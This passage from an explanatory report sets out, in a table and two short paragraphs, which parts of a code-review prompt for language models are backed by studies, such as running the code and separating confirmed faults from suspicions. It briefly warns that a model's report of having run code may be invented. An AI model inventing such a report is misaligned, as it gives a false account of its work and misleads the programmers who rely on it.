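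| Part of the prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judging only against the requirement | Shen and colleagues used a similar rule and saw few false alarms, but had no comparison group |
| Allowing and preferring "no fault found" | No direct test; a related prompt reduced false alarms and detections equally |
| Quoting the line and the requirement | No direct test; related checklists gave mixed results |
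| Giving an input that causes the failure | No direct test of the instruction |
| Running the code | The best-supported part, since Jin and Chen's filter greatly reduced false alarms, though it relied on existing tests |
| Separating confirmed faults from suspicions | Jin and Chen propose it but did not test it |

The programmer should repeat any run that the model reports, because the report is also generated text and could be invented.

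For an essay or a contract, the model can quote the passage it objects to and then check whether the document already answers the objection. Guttenbeil says models usually correct themselves when he asks them to do this. Whether the objection is right is still a matter of judgment, so "confirmed" should mean that a person has read the passage and agrees.
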